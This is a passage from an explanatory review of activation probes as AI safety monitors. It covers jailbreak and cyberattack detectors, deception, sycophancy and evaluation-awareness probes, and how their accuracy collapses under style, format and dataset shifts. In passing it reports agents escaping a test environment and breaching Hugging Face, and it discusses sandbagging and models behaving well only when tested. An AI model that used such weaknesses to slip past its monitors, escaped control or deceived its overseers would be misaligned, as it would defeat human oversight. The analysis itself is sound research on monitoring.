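Which monitor has the lowest error also depends on the weights. The researchers first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the probes were missing too many. Under the original weights, the selected probe had an error of 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. The researchers could adjust the probe's threshold for each set of weights, but Flash outputs only yes or no, so it made the same mistakes under both. With the stricter threshold used for the original weights, the selected probe missed 69.61% of attacks that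 a language model had rewritten as stories, compared with 42.46% under the final weights.

### A hundred runs and an automated search

The researchers trained each design 100 times from different random starting weights and kept the run with the lowest validation error. Compared with a typical run, this lowered test error by 0.3 percentage points for the median design and by 0.8 points on average, but slightly raised it for the linear moving-average probe. Switching from a typical run of the mean-pooled linear probe to a typical run of the best design lowered test error by 3.9 points.

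The researchers also automated the search for probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the best programs found so far. It started from an attention probe and tried about 2,500 variants, arriving at MultiMax independently early in the search. The final design uses both each head's highest and lowest values, along with several extra penalties on the weights.

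AlphaEvolve's final design had a test error of 2.53%, compared with 3.53% for the attention probe it started from. This gain was smaller than the validation scores had suggested. The researchers think part of the early progress was luck, because some random starting weights happened to suit the metric. The result is also weaker evidence of generalisation from short prompts to long ones than the selected probe's result. The probes trained only on short prompts, but the search received feedback on some long ones, so it could favour designs that handled them.

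The error bars are wide. When the training runs were resampled, the selected probe beat AlphaEvolve's design 51% of the time, so it is unclear which is better. Both beat the two linear probes in every resample. The probes' error bars cover only the chance involved in which training run the researchers picked, while Flash's cover only the uncertainty from the limited size of the test set. The probes' error bars would be wider if they included both.

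### A cascade with two thresholds

Probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models, so Kramár and colleagues also tested a cascade that combines the two. The probe classifies a prompt as harmless if its score is below a lower threshold and as an attack if its score is above an upper one, and Flash classifies the rest. The cascade of McKenzie and colleagues sent texts with scores near the median to the language model, but in real traffic those would be mostly ordinary chat. Kramár and colleagues instead set the thresholds according to how serious each kind of error is.

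A cascade costing about a fiftieth as much as Flash had a lower test error than Flash alone. The error was lowest when the probe passed 8% of prompts to Flash, according to the main results, or about 3%, according to an appendix. Combining the two makes sense because they miss different attacks. The selected probe missed 2.41% of known jailbreaks, while Flash missed 8.74%. On the attacks rewritten as stories, Flash missed 20.65%, about half the probe's rate.

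The advantage over Flash alone is uncertain, because the confidence intervals for most settings overlap. The researchers traced the cost curve by trying thresholds on the test data, which makes its best point look a little better than it would on new prompts. They don't consider this a problem, because they varied only one parameter.

### Does a detector need a weak probe?

Hewitt and Liang preferred probes with little room to memorise, and Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues compared representations at every level of probe complexity. Kramár and colleagues passed each activation through a small network and ten heads, and used AlphaEvolve to find additions that lowered the error.

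A detector arguably needs no separate limit on capacity, because a probe that has only memorised its training prompts will do badly on new ones, especially when they differ in length, format and source. Good test data therefore already penalises memorisation, and restricting the probe as well might rule out a better detector. Kramár and colleagues saw little or no overfitting on their validation data, even after 1,000 passes through the training set.

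I think the argument holds for memorised prompts but not for memorised cues.

A cyberattack probe that has learned the names of hacking tools may still score well on new prompts, just as a probe that has memorised the labels of a control task still scores well on held-out sentences. The long attacks in the test are short requests surrounded by code, and many of the other attacks are disguised short requests, so a tool name that identifies one version as an attack will often identify the others. Testing on new data lowers the score of a probe that relies on a cue only if the cue stops working there. The hard negatives help because they are harmless prompts full of attack vocabulary.

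It is also hard to judge the effect of capacity from these results, because the designs differ in other ways. The linear moving-average probe missed 1.73% of long attacks, while the attention probe, with its extra layers, missed 87.88%. On long prompts, the rule for combining scores mattered more than the classifier's power. Kramár and colleagues had also tuned their training settings for larger probes. On ordinary classification tasks, their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81 and their attention probe 0.98, but logistic regression, which is also linear, had reached 0.95 in earlier work. Most of the linear probe's apparent disadvantage therefore came from how they trained it.

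Choosing among many probe designs can also cause overfitting. Someone who tries 2,500 designs and keeps the one that scores best on the validation data can end up fitting the quirks of that data, even if every probe is small. This is probably part of why AlphaEvolve's gains shrank on the test data. A test set that played no part in the search would reveal the problem.

Even a perfect result on new data would support only the claim that the probe can detect attacks. The activations might already represent whether a prompt is an attack, or they might only retain enough information about its words for the probe's own layers to compute this.

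### Anthropic's linear probes

Anthropic had reached a similar design from a different starting point. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system of separate classifiers that guard against jailbreaks. The system increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 ordinary conversations.

Later in 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, tried to get the same protection by reusing computation the model already does. Retraining only the model's final layer as a detector worked better than a standalone classifier a quarter of the model's size. Linear probes matched a classifier 2% of the model's size and added almost no computation, though a classifier that small is a fairly weak baseline.

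*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) put a linear probe in front of a larger classifier. The probe reads activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, and its score determines which conversations go to a second stage, where the system averages that score with a small text classifier's. Errors were less correlated between the probe and the text classifiers than between pairs of text classifiers, which makes the probe useful in a cascade. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the new system adds about 1% more computation.

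The Anthropic probe is linear, yet it resisted attacks almost as well as the external classifiers. The researchers found that smoothing the scores and using a weighted loss were crucial. This fits the Gemini results, in which a linear probe did badly largely because of how Google's researchers trained it and combined its scores. The two systems aren't directly comparable, however. As *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a review of papers from that January, points out, Anthropic's probes read both prompts and answers, and they target chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Google's read only prompts, in the harder domain of cyberattacks.

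### Probes in deployed systems

Google has since put probes that detect cyberattacks into user-facing versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues say that their findings informed the design. The error rates they published come from test sets, so those rates don't show how often the deployed probes are wrong.

OpenAI monitors its own models for misbehaviour with a system whose first layer, "Layer 0", consists of activation probes (*How we detect frontier model misalignment*, 29 October 2026). According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI set the probes to catch as much as possible and accepts extra false alarms because a language model reviews whatever they flag. OpenAI sends frontier reinforcement-learning runs and internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent, directly to that language model.

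OpenAI is still evaluating whether the probes catch unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports, so it also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag. If the probes miss some behaviour every time and it occurs $k$ times, the chance that at least one case reaches the reviewer is

$$1 - 0.95^k$$

The sample has a 5% chance of including a single missed case, a 51% chance of including at least one of 14, and a 90% chance of including at least one of 45. It is therefore a good way to discover a persistent blind spot in the probes, but it would probably miss a single serious incident.

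OpenAI also replayed the July attack on Hugging Face, in which its agents had broken out of a test environment. Diario TI reports that in the replay, the system alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face in the original attack. OpenAI ran this test itself, and the result is for the whole system, so it is little evidence of how well the probes work.

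Anthropic has deployed a monitor that takes little compute and doesn't use a probe. After Claude answers, it writes a short hidden assessment of whether the conversation was harmful. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that this has run on much of Claude's traffic since June 2026. On Claude Fable 5, it caught 78% of the conversations flagged by a classifier that takes more compute, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the other classifier, so they leave out any harmful conversation that both missed.

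## Performance on new kinds of data

Showing that a probe can detect something in practice requires test data similar to the data it will be used on, which can differ from the training data in several ways.

Suppose a researcher trains a deception probe on a model's answers to trivia questions, after telling the model to answer some truthfully and others falsely. The easiest test uses a random fifth of the answers, held out from training. A harder one uses trivia answers that another group collected with its own prompts and formatting. The researcher could also keep the same questions but tell the model to answer like a pirate, or test the probe on a different kind of deception, such as deliberately failing an exam.

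| Test data | What success suggests | What failure can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Random split of the same collection | The probe did more than memorise individual examples | It overfitted, or the activations don't separate the classes in a way it can use |
| Another dataset for the same behaviour | It doesn't depend on the first dataset's topics or formatting | It did depend on them, or the two datasets define the behaviour differently |
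| The same task in a new style or format | It doesn't depend on the usual tone or layout | It did, or the new style also changed how the model behaves |
| Another kind of behaviour | It detects something that both kinds share | They share nothing it could use, or it learned only what is special to the first |

Failing the last test isn't always a fault. A probe that detects only lies about trivia still works for that purpose, and the failure matters only if someone calls it a deception detector. Real tests tend to combine several of these changes, which makes failures hard to explain. The long prompts on which some of the Gemini probes failed were an exception, because they mainly changed the format. The attacks inside them were ordinary short requests.

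### Holding out whole datasets

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much a random split flatters probes that detect malicious prompts. The data were 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, 47% of them malicious. They included jailbreaks, plainly harmful requests, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material such as an email that an AI agent reads. Fomin first used ordinary cross-validation, which shuffles all the prompts together, trains on four fifths and tests on the rest. Then Fomin trained a linear probe on every dataset except one, tested it on the missing one, and repeated this for each dataset. The AUROCs, pooled over all the test prompts, were:

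| Model | Random split | Whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

On a random split, the probes appear to perform equally well on all four models. Holding out datasets lowers their scores by 8 to 17 points and shows that the probes on the two smaller models are considerably worse.

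One likely reason for the gap is that eleven of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts. The Enron emails, for example, all count as harmless. A random split puts some of them in both the training and test sets, so a probe can label the test emails correctly just by recognising that they come from Enron. A separate classifier using the same Llama activations identified a prompt's dataset with 89.1% accuracy. But single-class datasets explain only part of the gap, because holding out the dataset still lowered accuracy by 12.5 points on average for the five datasets with a reasonable mix of both classes. *False Sense of Security* (2025) also trains probes on one pair of datasets and tests them on others, and traces their failures to surface cues.

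Fomin tried to improve accuracy on held-out datasets by removing the 16 directions in Llama's activations that best distinguished the datasets. Accuracy instead fell by 1.75 points overall, while removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing. The effect varied widely between datasets. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one set of email attacks and fell by 34 on a set of attacks against tool-using agents. The information that identifies a dataset therefore seems to overlap with the information the probe uses to find attacks. None of the seven remedies Fomin tried gained more than 0.7 points.

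The results for individual datasets are more useful to an operator than the pooled AUROC. With the threshold at 0.5, the probe on Llama wrongly flagged 0.4% of the prompts in a harmless dataset of everyday questions and instructions, but 17.4% of the Enron emails. It caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but 42.8% of those in HarmBench. It also caught 98.9% of the attacks on tool-using agents, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none, despite scoring 0.998 on a random split.

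Fomin also held out entire categories of attack, which lowered the pooled AUROC by only another 2.8 points. For most categories, then, an unfamiliar dataset was already nearly as hard as an unfamiliar kind of attack. The exception was harmful requests, where accuracy fell from 71.1% to 44.6% when neither AdvBench nor HarmBench was in the training data. This suggests that training on either dataset had helped the probe classify the other.

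Text classifiers also did worse on new kinds of data. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, caught 97.4% of the harmful requests, which it was built to detect, but only 27.4% of the injections hidden in emails, code and similar material. It raised false alarms on 3.0% of harmless prompts. At a threshold giving 3.7% false alarms, the probe caught 64.7% of the harmful requests and 53.1% of the injections.

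The test's reliability depends on the choice of datasets. Fomin points out that it understates the problem when the datasets share a method, because the held-out dataset is then not very new. Deliberate evasion is a separate risk, since someone who wants to evade a probe can keep changing an attack until it works.

### Asking the model to classify first

Tillman and Mossing compared probes with asking GPT-4o directly, and also combined probing with prompting. In "prompted probing", the model receives a description of the monitoring task, and the probe reads the activations that follow. They recommended this method where the extra computation is acceptable, because it needed less training data and generalised well.

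David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested which part of such a prompt helps on datasets the probe has never seen. They added a short instruction after the user's message, read the activation at its end, and discarded the instruction so that it couldn't affect the model's reply. In one version, they told the model to begin its response by classifying the input as malicious or benign. In another they used the meaningless labels A and B, in a third they only told the model to read the message carefully, and in a fourth they stated that the ocean covers most of the planet.

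They used three open models and 13 datasets, nine of which contained malicious prompts. The table shows the average change, in points, compared with adding nothing:

| Model | AUROC: malicious/benign | AUROC: A/B | Caught at 1% false positives: malicious/benign | Caught at 1% false positives: A/B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +3.8 | +3.6 | +19.6 | −8.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +0.6 | +1.2 | +4.5 | +4.2 |
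| Gemma-4-12B | +3.2 | +2.7 | +24.2 | +17.6 |

Asking the model for a classification improved the AUROC in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset, and the choice of labels hardly affected this measure. David and Fomin conclude that the format of a classification helps whatever the model is classifying, but this is true only of the ranking, which is what AUROC measures. At a 1% false positive rate on Llama, meaningful labels raised the average catch rate from about 31% to 51%, while the labels A and B lowered it to 22%.

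The gain is modest, far smaller than the 8 to 17 points that Fomin found missing, though the two studies score their probes slightly differently. The gain also depends on the probe. With probes that combine activations from the whole text, as the Gemini probes do, the remark about the ocean produced much of the benefit. On one layer of Gemma, the remark raised the AUROC of a MultiMax-style probe from 0.908 to 0.953, and the malicious/benign instruction raised it to 0.954.

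The averages also obscure bad failures on individual datasets. On a set of attempts to extract a secret password, the malicious/benign instruction lowered the share of attempts caught on Qwen from 14.9% to 0.5%, with an AUROC of 0.902. All the datasets were chat-style text, so the experiment did not test whether the method helps with agents that use tools or read long documents.

### Lying like a pirate

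In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested deception probes by changing the style and keeping the task the same. Four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, each answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once after being told to be honest and once after being told to answer falsely. Linear probes on the last token of the answer separated the two conditions with an AUROC of at least 0.998 on held-out examples.

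Kumar then added a request for one of eight styles to both instructions. The styles included pirate, Shakespearean, childlike, robotic and sarcastic. The probes were not retrained, and their average AUROC over the eight styles fell to 0.652 for the smallest model, 0.759 and 0.609 for the next two, and 0.485 for the largest, which is no better than guessing. Kumar attributed this to larger models following style instructions more faithfully, which overwrites the features the probes had learned.

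Training on varied styles appeared to fix this fragility. Kumar added answers in four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four. The average AUROC on the unseen styles was 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the 27-billion-parameter model. Kumar concludes that the fragility came from narrow training data, not from how the models represent deception.

Much of that recovery came from a change of layer. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the first experiment used layer 27 and the second used layer 34, because Kumar selected the layer again during the new training. On layer 34, a probe that had never trained on styled answers scored an AUROC of 0.921 on the same four styles, compared with 0.485 on layer 27. The change of layer therefore raised the AUROC by 0.436, and the varied training data raised it by another 0.062. Kumar acknowledges the change of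 layer and compares the probes with and without styled data on layer 34 only. The difference between model sizes also nearly disappears in the second experiment, where the probes without styled training data averaged 0.910 over all eight styles on the smaller model and 0.918 on the larger.

This makes the result less of a success for varied training data, but a better illustration of the problem with clean tests. Every layer past the first third of the network scored above 0.996 on clean data. A developer could not have told from those scores that one layer would keep working when the model talked like a pirate and another would fail completely.

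### From one kind of deception to another

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, ran the same five probes on three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B. Two used the difference of means, two used logistic regression, and one was an attention probe. Besides deception and high-stakes conversations, they looked for sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false claim. The ranges cover all five probes:

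| Behaviour | AUROC, same source | AUROC, new data | Caught at 1% false positives, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.948–1.000 | 0.571–0.722 | 1.8–7.5% |
| High stakes | 0.885–0.996 | 0.686–0.774 | 2.3–7.3% |
| Sycophancy | 0.928–0.976 | 0.802–0.879 | 1.8–20.0% |

At a 1% false positive rate, flagging answers at random would catch 1% of cases, so a catch rate of 1.8% is almost useless. The best deception probe would miss more than 90% of cases.

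The size of each drop depended on how closely the new data resembled the training data. The sycophancy probes were trained on claims about cities, translations and companies, and tested on claims about arithmetic in the same template, in which a professor states a belief and the assistant agrees or disagrees. The high-stakes probes were trained on single messages written by GPT-4o and tested on real conversations with several turns.

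The deception score combines very different results from two new datasets. In the training data, the model's answer was the same in both conditions, and only the system prompt differed, describing the assistant as honest or deceptive. The first new dataset also keeps the answer the same and changes the system prompt. In one example, a sales assistant tells a customer with a cotton allergy that a T-shirt contains no cotton, and the system prompt determines whether this is true. The probes scored between 0.818 and 0.992 on this dataset. The second dataset keeps the scenario the same and changes the answer. In one example, a student who has missed a deadline either admits to procrastinating or invents a grandmother's operation. The probes scored between 0.554 and 0.706 on this dataset. The combined score mostly reflects the second dataset because it has 742 examples, while the first has 54.

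Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' logistic regression probe had scored 0.964 on similar role-playing data with Llama-3.3-70B. On the high-stakes conversations, McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe had scored about 0.96, while Bajwa and Poesio got 0.755. Bajwa and Poesio think model size is the most plausible reason for the differences. It may be part of the reason, but the evidence they cite supports this only weakly, because McKenzie and colleagues' probe scored only about 0.03 lower on average with an 8-billion-parameter model than with a 70-billion-parameter one. Differences in the training data or the choice of layer could matter as much.

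Kumar tested transfer between three kinds of deception in every combination. These were false answers to factual questions, lies told in character, and answers that contradict what the model seems to believe. The AUROCs for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma were:

| Trained on | Factual questions | In character | Contradicting belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 1.00 | 0.460 | 0.147 |
| In character | 0.774 | 1.00 | 0.222 |
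| Contradicting belief | 0.402 | 0.502 | 1.00 |

Each probe is nearly perfect on the kind of deception it was trained on, but only one of the six transfers to another kind is much better than guessing. In the 4-billion-parameter model, though, the probe trained on lies told in character scored 0.874 and 0.854 on the other two kinds, so poor transfer isn't inevitable.

Kumar argues that the kinds of deception occupy separate regions of the activations, because moving each probe to the layer that works best for the new kind did not improve the average. The evidence is suggestive at most. The starting averages the paper gives for the two models in that comparison, 0.711 and 0.602, don't match the averages of its transfer scores, 0.575 and 0.418. Kumar also didn't search for a layer that transfers, and the style experiment showed that the layer with the best clean score may not be the one that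 transfers best.

### How a probe can do worse than guessing

A probe that had learned nothing relevant to the new data should score about 0.5. A score of 0.147 means that the probe usually ranks deceptive answers below honest ones, so it must be using information that distinguishes them.

A similar reversal occurs between role-playing and sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. In five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, linear probes trained on role-playing dialogues scored between 0.157 and 0.273 on sandbagging answers. Probes trained and tested on sandbagging scored at least 0.99. (Llama-3.3-70B had written all the answers and the smaller models only read them, so these results concern how the models represent deceptive text, not their own deception.)

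To see how this can happen, let $\Delta$ be the average activation of the deceptive answers in the new data minus the average of the honest ones. The average difference in a linear probe's scores is then $w \cdot \Delta$. If the scores in each class follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w \cdot \Delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. When $w \cdot \Delta$ is negative, the AUROC is below 0.5. On this assumption, an AUROC of 0.157 means that deceptive answers score about 1.4 standard deviations lower than honest ones.

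Suppose the first number in an activation measures how elaborate an answer is, and the second measures deception itself. In role-play, liars invent long stories, so the deceptive answers differ from the honest ones by (4, 1) on average. A difference-of-means probe uses exactly this as its $w$. On a multiple-choice test, an honest answer might come with a longer explanation, so that the difference is (−2, 1). The probe then gives

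$$w \cdot \Delta = 4 \times (-2) + 1 \times 1 = -7$$

and ranks the answers backwards, although deceptive answers are higher on the second number in both datasets. A probe with $w$ = (0, 1) would work on both. A score below chance therefore doesn't show that the model represents the two kinds of deception as opposites, or that they have nothing in common.

The example is made up, and nobody has established which feature causes the reversal in sandbagging. But the two datasets do differ greatly in format, since one contains free dialogue and the other multiple-choice answers. A probe can also score below chance when two labels agree in the training data but disagree in the new data, as with Jayabahu's allies and rivals.

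Reversing the sign of the scores would turn 0.157 into 0.843, which is evidence that the activations encode the difference between honest and deceptive sandbagging answers. The probe still fails as a detector, because an operator would need labelled examples of the new behaviour to know that the sign is wrong, and reversing it would make the probe perform badly on role-play.

### Can new data replace the older controls?

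Hewitt and Liang used control tasks with random labels, whereas developers of detectors mostly test on new data. New data has a clear advantage for their purpose because it can expose cues that nobody had thought of, such as Enron's formatting or a neutral tone of voice. A control task would not have revealed that a probe depends on these.

But a cue that all the datasets share can go unnoticed. The name of a hacking tool might be such a cue in the cyberattack tests. In Kumar's style experiment, every deceptive prompt began with the same instruction to give a false answer, and only the requested style changed. A probe that responds to the effects of that instruction would do well in any style. There is some evidence that this happened. In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model had given the correct answer anyway, and in the two models Kumar checked, the probes scored at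 least 0.998 on these examples as well as on the real lies. Kumar notes that such a probe could still help spot a model that is acting on deceptive instructions.

The sycophancy probes may have a similar problem. All the sycophantic replies agree with the user, but so do 29% of the other replies in the training data, because the user was right. Imagine a probe that detects only agreement. When it compares a sycophantic reply with a non-sycophantic one, it ranks the pair correctly 71% of the time and ties 29% of the time. If the arithmetic questions have the same proportions, its AUROC on them is

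$$0.71 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.29 = 0.855$$

Three of the five real probes scored below the agreement detector's 0.855 on arithmetic, and the best reached 0.879. At a 1% false positive rate, the agreement detector would catch about 3% of sycophantic replies, while four of the real probes caught between 1.8% and 5.2%. The probes scored above 0.855 on the familiar topics, so they had learned something more than agreement, but little of it may have carried over to arithmetic. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they did not check for this. They could do so by comparing sycophantic replies only with honest agreement, where an agreement detector scores 0.5.

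Adding more datasets from the same template would not have helped, because agreement would have correlated with the label in all of them. A developer has to suspect the cue and build a test that separates it from the behaviour. A baseline that uses only the text can sometimes reveal such a cue without anyone having to guess it, because the baseline's score stays high on the new data too.

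## What high-scoring safety probes turn out to detect

A probe that detects only agreement can pass for a sycophancy detector if the test data contain little honest agreement. Psychologists have long had the same problem with exams and questionnaires. They use the term construct validity for how well a score measures the property it is named for.

Suppose a school writes a maths test of long word problems. Pupils who do well on it should also do well on other maths tests (psychologists call this convergent validity), and their scores shouldn't depend much on something else, such as reading speed (discriminant validity). If pupils who are good at maths but slow at reading keep failing, the test partly measures reading, even if its scores are very consistent.

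In 1959, Campbell and Fiske introduced a procedure for checking both, as *AI Assisted Economics Measurement From Survey* (2026) recounts. Researchers measure several properties by several methods and compare all the results. Two measures can agree just because they work in the same way, so the methods have to differ.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* compared deception probes whose prompts named different kinds of deception. Scores from the probes for evasion, exaggeration, forgery and white lies, among others, correlated at 0.84 to 0.97. Control probes formed a separate cluster, which the researchers took as a sign that the deception probes detect something meaningful. The deception probes do seem to detect something in common, but they all came from the same contrast between an honest and a dishonest prompt, so they may simply be detecting a request to misbehave.

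Most of the misleading cues that researchers have found in safety probes belong to one of four groups:

| Cue | How it comes to match the label | A test that separates the two |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Tests are multiple-choice and ordinary requests aren't | Rewrite ordinary requests as multiple-choice questions |
| Vocabulary | Malicious prompts contain words like "kill" | Use the same words in harmless prompts |
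| Source dataset | All malicious prompts come from one collection and all harmless ones from another | Take both classes from the same collection |
| Stated instructions | The model lies only when a prompt tells it to | Keep the prompt the same and change the answer |

### "How to make a bread"

*False Sense of Security* trained probes on seven open models to distinguish malicious prompts from harmless ones. All the malicious prompts came from one dataset and all the harmless ones from another. On held-out prompts from these datasets, the probes were always more than 98% accurate.

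They then tested the probes on three datasets that the probes had not trained on. They describe the result as a drop of 15 to 99 points, although the smallest drop in their table is 4.2. The errors were very lopsided. On Dolly, a collection of harmless prompts, accuracy fell by 4 to 21 points, while on two collections of malicious prompts it fell by 56 to 99. Some of the results, as the percentage of prompts flagged, were:

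| Model | Malicious training data | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (malicious) | AdvBench (malicious) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 20.8 | 16.5 | 21.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The probe on Gemma flagged a larger share of the harmless prompts than of the malicious ones in HarmBench. The same happened in 14 of the 28 comparisons possible from the full results, so a badly placed threshold can't be the only problem. Fomin's probe, trained on 17 datasets instead of one per class, did far better on AdvBench.

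To find out which patterns the probes had learned, the researchers first trained classifiers that use only counts of words and short phrases. These classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate on the familiar data, and usually above 95%. Vocabulary was therefore enough to sort the prompts, though this doesn't show that the probes relied on it.

The next test is more direct. The researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The correct label was now "harmless", but the probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the edited prompts. (One passage in the paper treats lower accuracy on these prompts as what a probe with real understanding would show, but the rest of the analysis counts it as failure.)

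After GPT-4o paraphrased the edited prompts, the probes labelled 83% to 100% of them harmless. The researchers concluded that the probes had learned "instructional patterns", meaning the way malicious prompts are typically phrased. The first half of the experiment supports that conclusion well, but the second half, the paraphrasing, is less convincing. Similar probes also labelled most unfamiliar malicious prompts harmless, so the probes may have labelled the paraphrases harmless just because the text was unfamiliar. Paraphrasing the original harmful prompts too would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

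A final test checked whether the probes react to trigger words, using harmless questions from the XSTest dataset such as "How to kill a Python process". The probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of them. The high-stakes probe showed the same weakness when it reacted to the word "emergency", but this test also measured the error rate.

The models themselves did much better than the probes. When the researchers directly asked three of the models whether prompts were harmful, the models correctly classified at least 96.5% of the prompts in HarmBench and AdvBench, and almost all of the harmless ones. The probes' failure is therefore strong evidence that they are poor detectors, but it is not evidence that the models lack the information.

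The researchers also concluded that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing, because three kinds of classifier, including one with a hidden layer, all failed in the same way. This conclusion is too broad, since they trained all three on data in which phrasing predicted the label, and nothing in those data favored detecting harm over detecting phrasing.

XSTest makes better training data because alarming words appear in both its harmless and its unsafe requests. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes on it for four model families. The probes' AUROC was 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best classifier that used only the text. On prompts that other people had written by a different method, the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840 and the text classifier scored 0.640. The probes had learned more than vocabulary, but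 for two of the four families most of their advantage disappeared on the new prompts.

Researchers can also test probes by deleting words that predict malicious intent, rather than adding them to harmless prompts. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that removing highly predictive words lowered the AUROC of malicious-intent probes from 1.0 to below 0.10, and attributes the drop to the probes' reliance on vocabulary. But a probe that had only lost its cue should score about 0.5. A score below 0.10 means the probes still separated the two classes but usually ranked harmless prompts as more malicious, so the deletions may have introduced a new cue.

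### Being tested, or reading a multiple-choice question

Some language models can tell tests from ordinary use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. It matters because a model could behave well only in tests. Asking a model whether it thinks it is being tested may make the conversation look like a test, so researchers have turned to probes.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built pairs of texts in which Llama-3.3-70B is asked whether it is in a test, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". They used the difference between the average activations for the two answers as a probe. On a benchmark containing descriptions of test and non-test situations, the probe had an AUROC of 0.816. Prompt length alone scored 0.584 and the number of special characters 0.598, so neither cue explains the result. The 0.816 is probably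 a little high, because they chose the best of 80 layers using the same benchmark.

Nguyen and colleagues then ran the probe on prompts from four datasets that other researchers use to study deception. It classified 37% of the prompts in one dataset as test-like, and 81%, 94% and 100% in the others. They suggested that the model can easily recognise such tests as artificial. But when they looked at the prompts with the most extreme scores, the test-like ones often had more structure or formatting. The probe also classified maths questions from ordinary users as test-like if they resembled benchmark problems.

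Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the format of a prompt from its context. The study used four groups of prompts:

- questions from standard benchmarks
- requests that users had sent to a chatbot
- the same kind of requests after another language model had rewritten them as benchmark questions
- the opening lines of conversations from a dialogue benchmark, to represent a test in a casual format

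The standard probe trained on only the first two groups, as earlier studies had done, while the "paired" probe trained on all four. The figures are the percentages that each probe called "evaluation" in Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training | Benchmark questions | Dialogue openings | User requests | Rewritten user requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| Paired | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

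Devbunova matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and user requests, so length can't explain why the standard probe separated them. The probe classified almost none of the requests as "evaluation" after they were rewritten in an academic tone with their structure unchanged. It seems to respond to layout, not formal language.

A small example shows why adding the other two groups makes such a difference. Suppose the benchmark format raises the first number in an activation by 6, and being a test raises the second by 2. The benchmark questions are then at (6, 2) and the user requests at (0, 0). The difference of means is $d$ = (6, 2), and the halfway point has a score of

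$$6 \times 3 + 2 \times 1 = 20$$

A rewritten user request is at (6, 0) and scores 36, so the probe classifies it as a test. A test in a casual format is at (0, 2) and scores 4, so the probe classifies it as ordinary use. When the training data includes all four groups, the tests average (3, 2) and the ordinary requests average (3, 0). The format cancels out, leaving $d$ = (0, 2) with a threshold of 2. The rewritten request now scores 0 and the casual test scores 4, so the probe classifies both correctly.

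The real results have the same pattern, but they don't show that the paired probe detects evaluation in general. All its ordinary requests came from one collection of chatbot conversations and all its tests came from benchmarks, so the source dataset still predicted the label. The dialogue openings are also a poor substitute for casual tests, as Devbunova acknowledges, because they have lost the question that made them part of a test. Although the paired probe had learned to ignore the multiple-choice format, it didn't recognise tests of a different kind. When Devbunova ran both probes on AdvBench and HarmBench, two other collections of test prompts, neither probe labelled any prompt "evaluation".

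The 94.5% has another possible interpretation. Someone who receives a multiple-choice question with four options would reasonably suspect a test, even if the question was rewritten from a request for help. If evaluation awareness means that a model takes a prompt to be a test, "evaluation" may be the correct label for a rewritten request. The experiment shows that the standard probe can't detect where a prompt came from, but it doesn't show whether the model took the prompt to be a test.

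It also does not directly refute Nguyen and colleagues, whose chosen probe came from pairs with the same format on both sides. But it gives a simpler explanation for their result on the deception datasets, and they could check that explanation by rewriting those prompts as ordinary messages.

The same problem affects studies of how models reason. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) points out that researchers often take their examples of each type of reasoning from a different dataset. A probe that seems to distinguish the types may instead be detecting differences in vocabulary, prompt structure and formatting.

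### Text that gives the behaviour away

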